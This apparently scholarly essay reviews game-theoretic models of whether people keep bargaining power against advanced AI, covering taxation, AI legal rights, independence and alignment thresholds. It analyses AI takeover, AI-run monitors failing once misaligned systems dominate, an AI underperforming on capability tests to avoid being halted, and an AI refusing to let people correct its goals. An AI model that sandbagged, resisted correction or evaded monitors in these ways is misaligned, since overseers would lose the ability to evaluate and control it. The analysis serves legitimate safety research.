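S (stealing a large store) > E (buying zinc) > I (ignoring people) > s (stealing a small store).

The AI has to wait for zinc it has paid for in advance, so the deal is worth βE, where β is its discount factor over the wait. It will pay in advance if

β ≥ I / E.

If buying zinc is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30, the AI pays when its patience, β, is at least 0.6. A less patient AI leaves people alone. People still have a reason to deliver the zinc after the AI pays them, because it would otherwise take what little they own.

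| Situation | What the AI does | How people fare |
|---|---|---|
| A government can punish theft at a cost worth paying | Buys zinc | They get the full price |
| People can move to a rival AI | Takes part if patient; otherwise takes everything and many leave | They lose part of their output, or lose everything once and then live under the rival |
| One AI rules everywhere | Takes part if patient; otherwise takes everything | They lose part of their output, or all of it |
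| The AI has one chance to take, and people mine only for themselves | Pays in advance if patient; otherwise ignores them | They get the full price, or live at subsistence |

Thompson's own payoffs contradict his claim that people become worse off at each step. An AI that pays in advance leaves them as well off as an effective government would, and better off than an AI that taxes them. In this model, people benefit more from being able to withhold work than from the AI's long-term interest in their output.

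The result depends on a change in the AI's payoffs. Thompson now assumes the AI would rather buy zinc than steal from people who have little, but he assumed the reverse when one AI ruled everywhere. The change is reasonable if people at subsistence have almost nothing, but under the old ranking the AI would rob them instead of paying.

It also depends on people being able to refuse to work. This AI can seize zinc, but not the miners or the land that feeds them. An AI strong enough to take anything could presumably punish anyone who stopped mining, much as South Africa's pass laws punished workers who left their jobs. It could also take their fields, so they couldn't feed themselves without mining. With no long-term interest in their output, it would then have little reason to treat them well.

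Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is impatient. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it would have no natural lifespan and could keep backup copies of itself. Some researchers want to make AI safer by having it care only about the near future. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because such an AI would have no reason to leave people anything.

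### Letting AI own property and sue

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider a more even contest. They focus mainly on AIs of "moderate power", whose abilities fall within a wide range around the human level. Such an AI could do people terrible harm but might lose an all-out fight.

They argue that current law pushes both sides towards that fight. A company owns its AI, so it can delete or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the police and courts will support it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike first. Killing one executive would only provoke retaliation, so it would want to disable people permanently. People have the same reason to disable the AI. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

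| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI changes nothing, because it already expects people to shut it down. People cannot credibly promise not to shut it down, because they would gain by breaking the promise. The two sides could sign a treaty not to attack, but if one of them broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it.

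Courts can enforce small bargains, however. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time, and sue a buyer who didn't pay. Property rights would stop the company that built the AI from confiscating its earnings. The right to sue for damage would stop buyers from getting a low price by threatening to destroy the AI. An AI with money would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence.

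In the model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack.

In this calculation, a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for impatience would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade were worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would still be worth more. Peace therefore requires either a very patient AI or a great many trades in a short time. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements.

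Each side must also trust the other. Even when trade is valuable, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking than by waiting. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side and the other payoffs are unchanged, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could help by giving both sides the same expectation.

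They note that cooperation also requires trade to have no fixed end. If both sides knew that trade would become worthless in a particular year, each would have a reason to attack just before then, and because each could foresee this, each would want to attack sooner. As with Fearon's declining states, a reliable forecast that AI would soon stop needing people could lead to conflict while it still needed them.

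Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. In one experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Salib and Goldstein also cite Jha's study of Indian ports, but Muslims in those ports had a trading network that Hindus could not copy, so the study is weak evidence about what happens when one side can learn to do everything the other does.

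Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AIs capable enough to reliably overpower humanity. Such an AI might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, so legal rights would give it no reason for restraint. They don't assume that every superintelligence would be like this, because even a very capable one might find people worth hiring. They would also deny AIs any right to improve or freely copy themselves, because people would find it harder to keep their promises to an AI that might soon become far stronger than them.

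### If machines could mine the zinc

Both arguments assume that people can supply something the AI could not get more efficiently by using the same land, ore and energy itself. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. He suggests that a superintelligence would rather use its computing power for nanomachines or interstellar engineering than for mining.

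Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It might hire people to maintain its servers so that it could devote all its computing power to the search. Like Smith, they accept that such trade works only if people do not use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

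Thompson's AI can tax people or rob them, but it cannot replace them. Suppose the AI that rules everywhere could also replace them. To do so, it would take this year's 100 tonnes, clear the miners off the land, and spend the equivalent of 150 tonnes on machines. From the next year, the machines would deliver 80 tonnes a year after upkeep. Taxing people on the same land yields only 60 tonnes a year, because they need the other 40 to live and keep working. The table shows what each plan is worth to the AI today, in tonnes of zinc.

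| The AI's patience (δ) | Tax people every year | Take everything, keep the people | Take everything, replace the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86 | **109** | −16 |
| 0.7 | **200** | 147 | 137 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 280 | **670** |

As in Thompson's model, an impatient AI robs people and a moderately patient one taxes them. But a very patient AI is willing to pay for machines that take years to earn back their cost, so the patience that Thompson expects to protect people would lead it to replace them. If the machines delivered less than 60 tonnes a year, the AI would do better to keep taxing people, however patient it was.

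People's other defences also fail once machines are cheaper than human workers. Moving to a rival AI helps only if the rival has a use for them. Refusing to mine does not hurt the AI if it would rather have the land. Legal rights would still let the AI trade with people, but if it gained nothing from each trade, even a long series of trades would not be worth more to it than an attack.

People might have to be much cheaper than machines for the AI to buy from them. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) modelled two parties who each divide their spending between their own products and the other's. A party keeps the money it spends on its own products, but money it spends on the other's may be slow to return. In their model, the two trade only if each gets at least twice as much value per dollar from the other as from itself. An AI that could get 1.5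 tonnes from people for the price of 1 tonne from its own mine would still use its own mine. The exact factor of two means little, because the model holds prices and spending habits fixed and leaves out theft, but a small cost advantage may still not be enough to keep people in business.

The case for trade or taxation is strongest while replacing people takes a lot of resources. If the machines in the example required 500 tonnes instead of 150, even an AI with a δ of 0.9 would go on taxing people. The AI might also lose a lot of resources clearing the land if people fought back or wrecked the mines. But the machines would require fewer resources as AI got better at designing and building them, and people could do little to stop this if they no longer controlled the factories.

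Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people have, but that might harm them while pursuing its goals, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to be more careful, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But an AI that wanted nothing people owned would have no reason to accept their payment.

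## What leverage people keep once AI needs nothing from them

An AI that no longer needed human work could still want the land, energy and materials that people own. In his 2026 preprint, Mohseni asked whether people dealing with such an AI would be at least as well off as before AI existed, a higher standard than survival. An AI that could defeat people, or outbid them for land, could greatly worsen what they would get without a deal. They might then accept a peaceful deal that left them poorer than if nobody had built the AI.

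### How much the AI would give up

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for everything that both could use. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how much they can do with what they have. This payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI then makes resources more productive. If it raises s to 5, people can reach 0.63 with only a fifth of the resources, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. Mohseni writes this share as x_h.

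The AI in the model tries to produce as much of something as possible, and θ measures its independence from people. If people get enough to keep working and maintain their institutions, the AI produces at its full rate. If they don't, it produces only a fraction θ of that. θ ranges from 0, where the AI produces nothing without people, to 1, where it produces just as much without them.

Suppose people need only a small share of the resources, such as 0.05, to keep working. An AI with θ = 0.9 could take all the resources, lose people's help and still produce 90 per cent of its maximum. It would therefore give people at most a tenth of the resources in return for their help, and in general at most 1 − θ.

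| AI's independence (θ) | Most it would give people | People's payoff from that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 1 | nothing | 0 |

Exchange can keep people above their previous standard of living only while θ is below 0.8. At 0.9, their work is still useful to the AI, but not valuable enough for exchange to maintain that standard.

People may also be able to hurt the AI. If they could destroy a fraction γ of its maximum output when bargaining failed, it would give up that much more to avoid the loss. Mohseni's main result adds the two kinds of leverage together. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them better off than before AI only if

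x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The table assumes that γ is 0, so people have only their usefulness to bargain with.

This condition does not depend on how capable the AI is. A more capable AI produces more both with and without people's help, in the same proportion, so even an extremely capable AI would have to pay people well if it could do little without them. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. Cotra and Lee both expect this to happen eventually, though their forecasts differ by decades. It might never happen if new tasks that only people could do kept appearing. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking both what AI can do and how much of its labour, chips and power still requires people.

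The condition gives the most that people could get, and a skilled or patient AI might give them much less. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it gives people just enough to keep them working, or their fallback if that is higher. A share of 0.05 gives people a payoff of 0.22. If they would lose half of what they had before AI in a breakdown, their fallback is 0.32, so they get 0.32 even from an AI that can do nothing without them. Similarly, South Africa's mines paid low wages to workers they could not operate without because those workers had so little to fall back on.

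If several AIs competed for human help, they would have to offer people more. But competition could raise people's share to at most 1 − θ, because beyond that point the winning AI would do better without human help.

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters, with γ set to 0 so that the AI doesn't care about people. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 per cent of them, but people ended up better off in only 37 per cent. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the parameters, so they are not forecasts.

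Mohseni concludes that even in very unequal biological partnerships that have lasted a long time, the weaker partner lasts while the stronger one needs it, or on terms that the stronger one sets by controlling its reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, have lived inside other cells for more than a billion years, but most of their genes have moved to the host cell's nucleus, which gives the host control over them. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria altogether after it acquired another way to do their essential work. People who hope for a partnership with AI presumably don't want it to have the kind of control over them that farmers have over cattle.

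### Who controls the chokepoint

Most people could lose their leverage while AI still depended heavily on human work. Suppose an AI needs an input that either of two countries can supply. Each country's payoff was 0.63 before AI and would be 0.3 with no deal. If one country asks for 0.6, the other can win the contract by asking for 0.59. They keep undercutting each other until the winner gets 0.3, the same as if it had sold nothing.

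Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs the input, as long as it can buy from any of several identical groups. A sole supplier avoids the problem, and so do several suppliers who refuse to sell separately. Emerson's coalition would therefore matter as much against an AI as against an employer, but it would be harder to form because it might have to include workers in rival countries.

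Some proposals for governing AI rely on control of chips and data centres. That control would give leverage to whoever had it, such as ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and the few governments that decide where those machines can go. Other people would benefit only if those in control shared the gains. A government that got most of its income by selling chips to AI would need little from its own citizens, much like the ruler of an oil state.

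In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls everything that the AI needs from people. This elite stays above its pre-AI level without any goodwill from the AI until θ passes 0.92, while everyone else already needs a great deal of goodwill at θ = 0.5. But he also assumed that everyone else had less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. When he gave them the same bargaining power and conflict losses as the elite, they needed no goodwill at θ = 0.5 either. The gap therefore comes from those two assumptions, and the elite's control over what the AI needs matters in the example mainly as a reason to think them realistic.

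### How much the AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1 and people can't hurt the AI, it gives them resources only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this with a number α, the AI's alignment. The AI tries to maximise

(1 − α) × its own output + α × people's payoff.

An AI with α = 0 cares only about its own output, and one with α = 1 cares only about people.

Suppose the AI has all the bargaining power and a capability of κ, meaning that it would produce κ if it had all the resources. Giving people slightly more costs it κ of output per unit of resources. When people have a share of 0.2, it raises their payoff by about 1.84 per unit. The AI will therefore go beyond 0.2 only if α × 1.84 is greater than (1 − α) × κ, which means that α must be greater than

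κ / (κ + 1.84).

An AI with a capability of 10 needs an alignment of about 0.84, and one with a capability of 100 needs about 0.98. Better bargaining by people would not remove this requirement, because however bargaining power is divided, the AI would need at least 0.76 in the first case and 0.97 in the second.

The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure the AI's output and people's welfare. The trend doesn't depend on those units, but it does require what Mohseni calls insatiable goals. He assumes that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to the AI relative to its worth to people. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has insatiable goals, but one that stops at a million does not. When Mohseni solved the model with insatiable goals, about 42 per cent of parameter combinations required an alignment of 0.9 or more. None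 did when he used goals that gained no value as capability grew.

This care would also have to survive while developers copied, changed and replaced AI systems. Suppose aligned systems leave people a fifth of their resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and every system grows in proportion to what it keeps. The misaligned systems will grow faster unless someone catches and punishes them. If those caught lose half their resources, monitors must catch at least 40 per cent of misaligned systems to remove the advantage. Developers could also punish a system by retiring it, and customers could do so by no longer using it.

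Using AI to monitor AI makes this riskier. Suppose the monitors come from the same population as the systems they check, and would catch 80 per cent of misaligned systems if all the monitors were honest. Once misaligned systems make up more than half of the population, too few honest monitors remain to stop them from taking over. A single generous AI would not be enough to protect people either, because it would give away resources while less generous systems kept theirs and grew. Developers might prevent this by choosing carefully which systems to copy, so the result depends on whether developers or competition between systems determines which systems spread.

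### Hurting the AI or halting it

People who had nothing to sell could still bargain by threatening to cut power lines or wreck data centres. If they could destroy 3 units of the AI's output and its capability is 10, then γ is 0.3, and the AI would give up more than the fifth of resources that people need, even if it could do without their work. If its capability grows to 100 and people can still destroy only 3 units, γ falls to 0.03. The AI would then give them at most 3 per cent of the resources, for a payoff of 0.14.

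Mohseni assumes that people's power to do damage will fall behind in this way. It might keep up if people also had powerful AI on their side, or if the AI's factories stayed concentrated in a few vulnerable places. He recommends preserving this power because it is the only leverage left once AI can do without human work. But preserving it would give the AI a standing reason to disarm people, and the AI could spread out its factories and guard them.

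People would be in a stronger position if they acted before AI became independent. Mohseni considers two periods, between which people can halt AI's progress and keep the current deal. Suppose this deal gives people a payoff of 0.8 and lets the AI produce 5. If development continues, the AI will be able to produce 100 with all the resources, but it will leave people only a tenth of them. People would then get 0.39 and the AI 90, so people choose to halt and keep their 0.8. Both sides would have done better with a binding promise to leave people four-tenths of the resources, which would have given people 0.86 and the AI 60. This is Fearon's commitment problem, with people as the declining side.

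This problem can remain even if the AI cares somewhat about people. In one calculation, Mohseni varied how independent the AI would become and how much bargaining power it would gain. With no alignment, people halted in 65 per cent of cases even though both sides could have done better. The figure rose to 86 per cent at an alignment of 0.8, because an AI that cared somewhat gave people such a good deal early on that they had more to lose later. It fell to 43 per cent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998.

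To halt in time, people also have to know how capable the AI is. If they would shut down any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to do badly on tests. Suppose that continuing is worth 100 to the AI and that evaluators detect 60 per cent of attempts to hide. Hiding then gives the AI a 40 per cent chance of continuing, which is worth 40, so it will hide if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 40. An aligned AI has the same incentive if it values continuing, perhaps because it expects to do people good, so evaluators who caught an AI hiding its abilities could not conclude from this that it was misaligned.

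Mohseni's remedy is to base the decision to halt on more than capability. A harder problem is that his model treats humanity as one decision-maker, whereas an actual halt would require agreement between companies and governments that fear falling behind one another. Kulveit and colleagues saw the same obstacle to most limits on AI.

### Terms fixed early

A binding promise would let both sides avoid a halt to the AI's development, but they would have to agree on its terms while people could still impose one. An AI that expected people to stop its development tomorrow would offer far more today than it would once they no longer could. Mohseni points out that a later agreement, however well designed, would reflect the AI's bargaining power at that time.

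The promise also has to bind an AI that may eventually be much cleverer than the people who wrote it. South Africa's interim constitution guaranteed the National Party cabinet posts, and courts could have enforced that guarantee against the ANC. A superintelligent AI might ignore any court, so an agreement with it would need a stronger safeguard than a constitution, such as hardware that people could inspect or a goal that the AI could not change. Nobody yet knows how to make either reliable against such an AI.

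Reliable commitments would also have dangers. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), they can help parties who distrust each other to cooperate, but they can also make extortion easier and leave no way out when the stakes are high. An AI that could bind itself to leave people a fifth of the world's energy could also bind itself to black out a city unless people paid. And if the drafters of a commitment made a mistake, such as protecting farmland but forgetting the water it needs, people might have no way to correct it. They could reserve a right to renegotiate, but the AI would be the stronger party by the time they used it.

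### Living on property under the AI's law

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) thought that people worried too much about whether future robots would share their values. He argued that a person choosing a country to retire to would want people she liked, low prices and little risk of theft or violence, and would be unlikely to check surveys of the inhabitants' values. Once robots were vastly more capable than people, everyone would be like that retiree, with few skills to sell but property to live on. Hanson expected the income from that property to buy a comfortable life in a very rich world, as long as the robots respected people's property under the same law that kept the peace among themselves.

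That shared law is the strongest part of the argument. An AI that owned property might want courts to protect it from other AIs, and those AIs might stop trusting a court that let an AI rob people. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, similarly argues that a social contract benefiting both people and AIs would be more stable than human control backed by threats.

However, a legal system can protect its powerful members from one another without protecting anyone else. South African courts enforced contracts between white businesses while the state was taking land from Black farmers. AIs could likewise agree on a law that protected only their own property. One of Hanson's readers replied that a shared law would have to stop any one party from centralising power, and thought this more likely if many AIs kept each other in check.

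In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) made a case for AI legal rights similar to Salib and Goldstein's. In the discussion that followed, he argued that it would still hold once people had little economic value. He thought AIs might adopt a norm against harming the weak because each would expect newer systems to overtake it. He suggested that people protect the elderly partly because they know they will grow old themselves. He also expected people to fit into AI society better than wild animals fit into ours, since people can negotiate and plan ahead, and might enhance their own minds to keep up.

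Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that such norms work among people because almost everyone wants to fit in. Perhaps one person in a hundred doesn't care about prevailing norms, and the other 99 will punish him even when doing so hurts them somewhat. If nearly every AI were like that one person, rules would hold only where someone imposed them by force, and the enforcers would be as selfish as everyone else. The AIs could also all gain by agreeing to seize people's property and divide it among themselves. The AIs might prefer negotiating to fighting, but the negotiation would amount to extortion, and people would get worse terms as they became easier to defeat.

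Barnett answered that even then people would probably be no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would make the economy so much larger. He expected people to get something like a comfortable retirement, and acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view. Mohseni's model shows that a defence would also have to explain why an AI would share the wealth. A larger economy increases both what the AI could give and what it could keep, so growth alone would not give an AI that neither cares about people nor needs them a reason to leave them anything.

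Mohseni replies to the argument from law by asking who would enforce the law. If another AI does, people's safety depends on how much that AI cares about them. If the law is a constraint built into every AI, it is a kind of alignment. This reply is persuasive for a single dominant AI or a united group of AIs, but less so for many AIs of similar strength, especially if people and AIs owned shares in the same companies. Seizing people's shares could then put the AIs' own claims in doubt, which could at least make Byrnes's agreement harder to reach.

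Even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only people who own property. A person with no land or savings would need a government to support her by taxing the AIs or the human owners, and that government would need some power over those it taxed.

### Cheap to keep

People might need so little that an AI could provide it and give up almost nothing. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave people their sunlight and capture all the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* that superintelligences that didn't care about people would not leave even that. He compared them to a man with $170 billion, who has no reason to hand over $77 just because he can easily afford it.

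An AI that cared a little about people might still pay them, and growth could increase how much it pays for the same amount of care. The next table extends the earlier calculation, in which the AI doesn't need people and has all the bargaining power. In the last two rows, the value of the AI's goal doesn't increase as its capability grows.

| Value of the AI's goal | People's productivity (s) | Share people need (x_h) | Alignment required |
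|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

If people's productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability, as in the third row, the AI needs no more alignment than it did at the start. If its goal also stops growing in value, a little care is enough. So the disagreement is largely about whether people's needs will shrink as fast as the AI's uses for resources grow. Mohseni doubts they will, because people will always need some land, food and energy, and an AI with an open-ended goal can use whatever resources it gets. Nobody has yet built an AI with open-ended goals on this scale, so neither side has much evidence.

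People may want to be able to correct the AI, as well as to have food and comfort. Mohseni considers a population that values this ability and finds that an AI with limited goals needs some alignment to allow it. Suppose that people give control a weight of 0.2 in their welfare, that full control would let them correct the AI half the time, and that the AI's goal is worth 0.8 to it. The AI would then accept full control only if its alignment were at least 0.67. If better oversight let people correct it every time, the minimum would rise to 0.8, because the AI would give up more by accepting control. An AI might therefore be willing to feed people for ever but refuse to let them change its goals.

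### Left alone

The AI might have no interest in what people own. If it could get everything it wanted elsewhere, people could carry on as before when bargaining failed. Mohseni accepts this. In his model, people fall back on their pre-AI payoff minus whatever they would lose in a breakdown. They keep the full 0.63 if they lose nothing and 0.32 if they lose half. An AI that neither needed people nor cared about them would end the partnership in both cases, but people would be poorer than before only in the second.

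Even without a war, an AI could legally buy up so much land and energy that people could no longer afford them. Smith allowed this exception to his argument about jobs. In Mohseni's view, an AI with insatiable goals would eventually seek these resources, wherever it looked first.

Barnett thinks people's weakness would give them some protection. As they lost control of governments and the economy, AIs could harm them more easily but would have less to gain from it. He compares them to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone's goals because they have so little influence. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, others would have a reason to oppose them.

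This is a good argument against the fear that AI would attack people as rivals, but it is weaker if the AI wants their land. Long before Barnett asked his question, farmers and settlers had taken most of the land that hunter-gatherers once used, and many of the remaining hunter-gatherers live in places too dry, cold or remote for farming. The Native Americans in Wright's example also lost land, though they did not run the settlers' government. Barnett recognised that people often kill wild animals by clearing forests, without meaning them any harm, but he argued that humans are different because they can negotiate. Native Americans could negotiate too, and signed hundreds of treaties with the United States, which broke many of them when settlers wanted the land.
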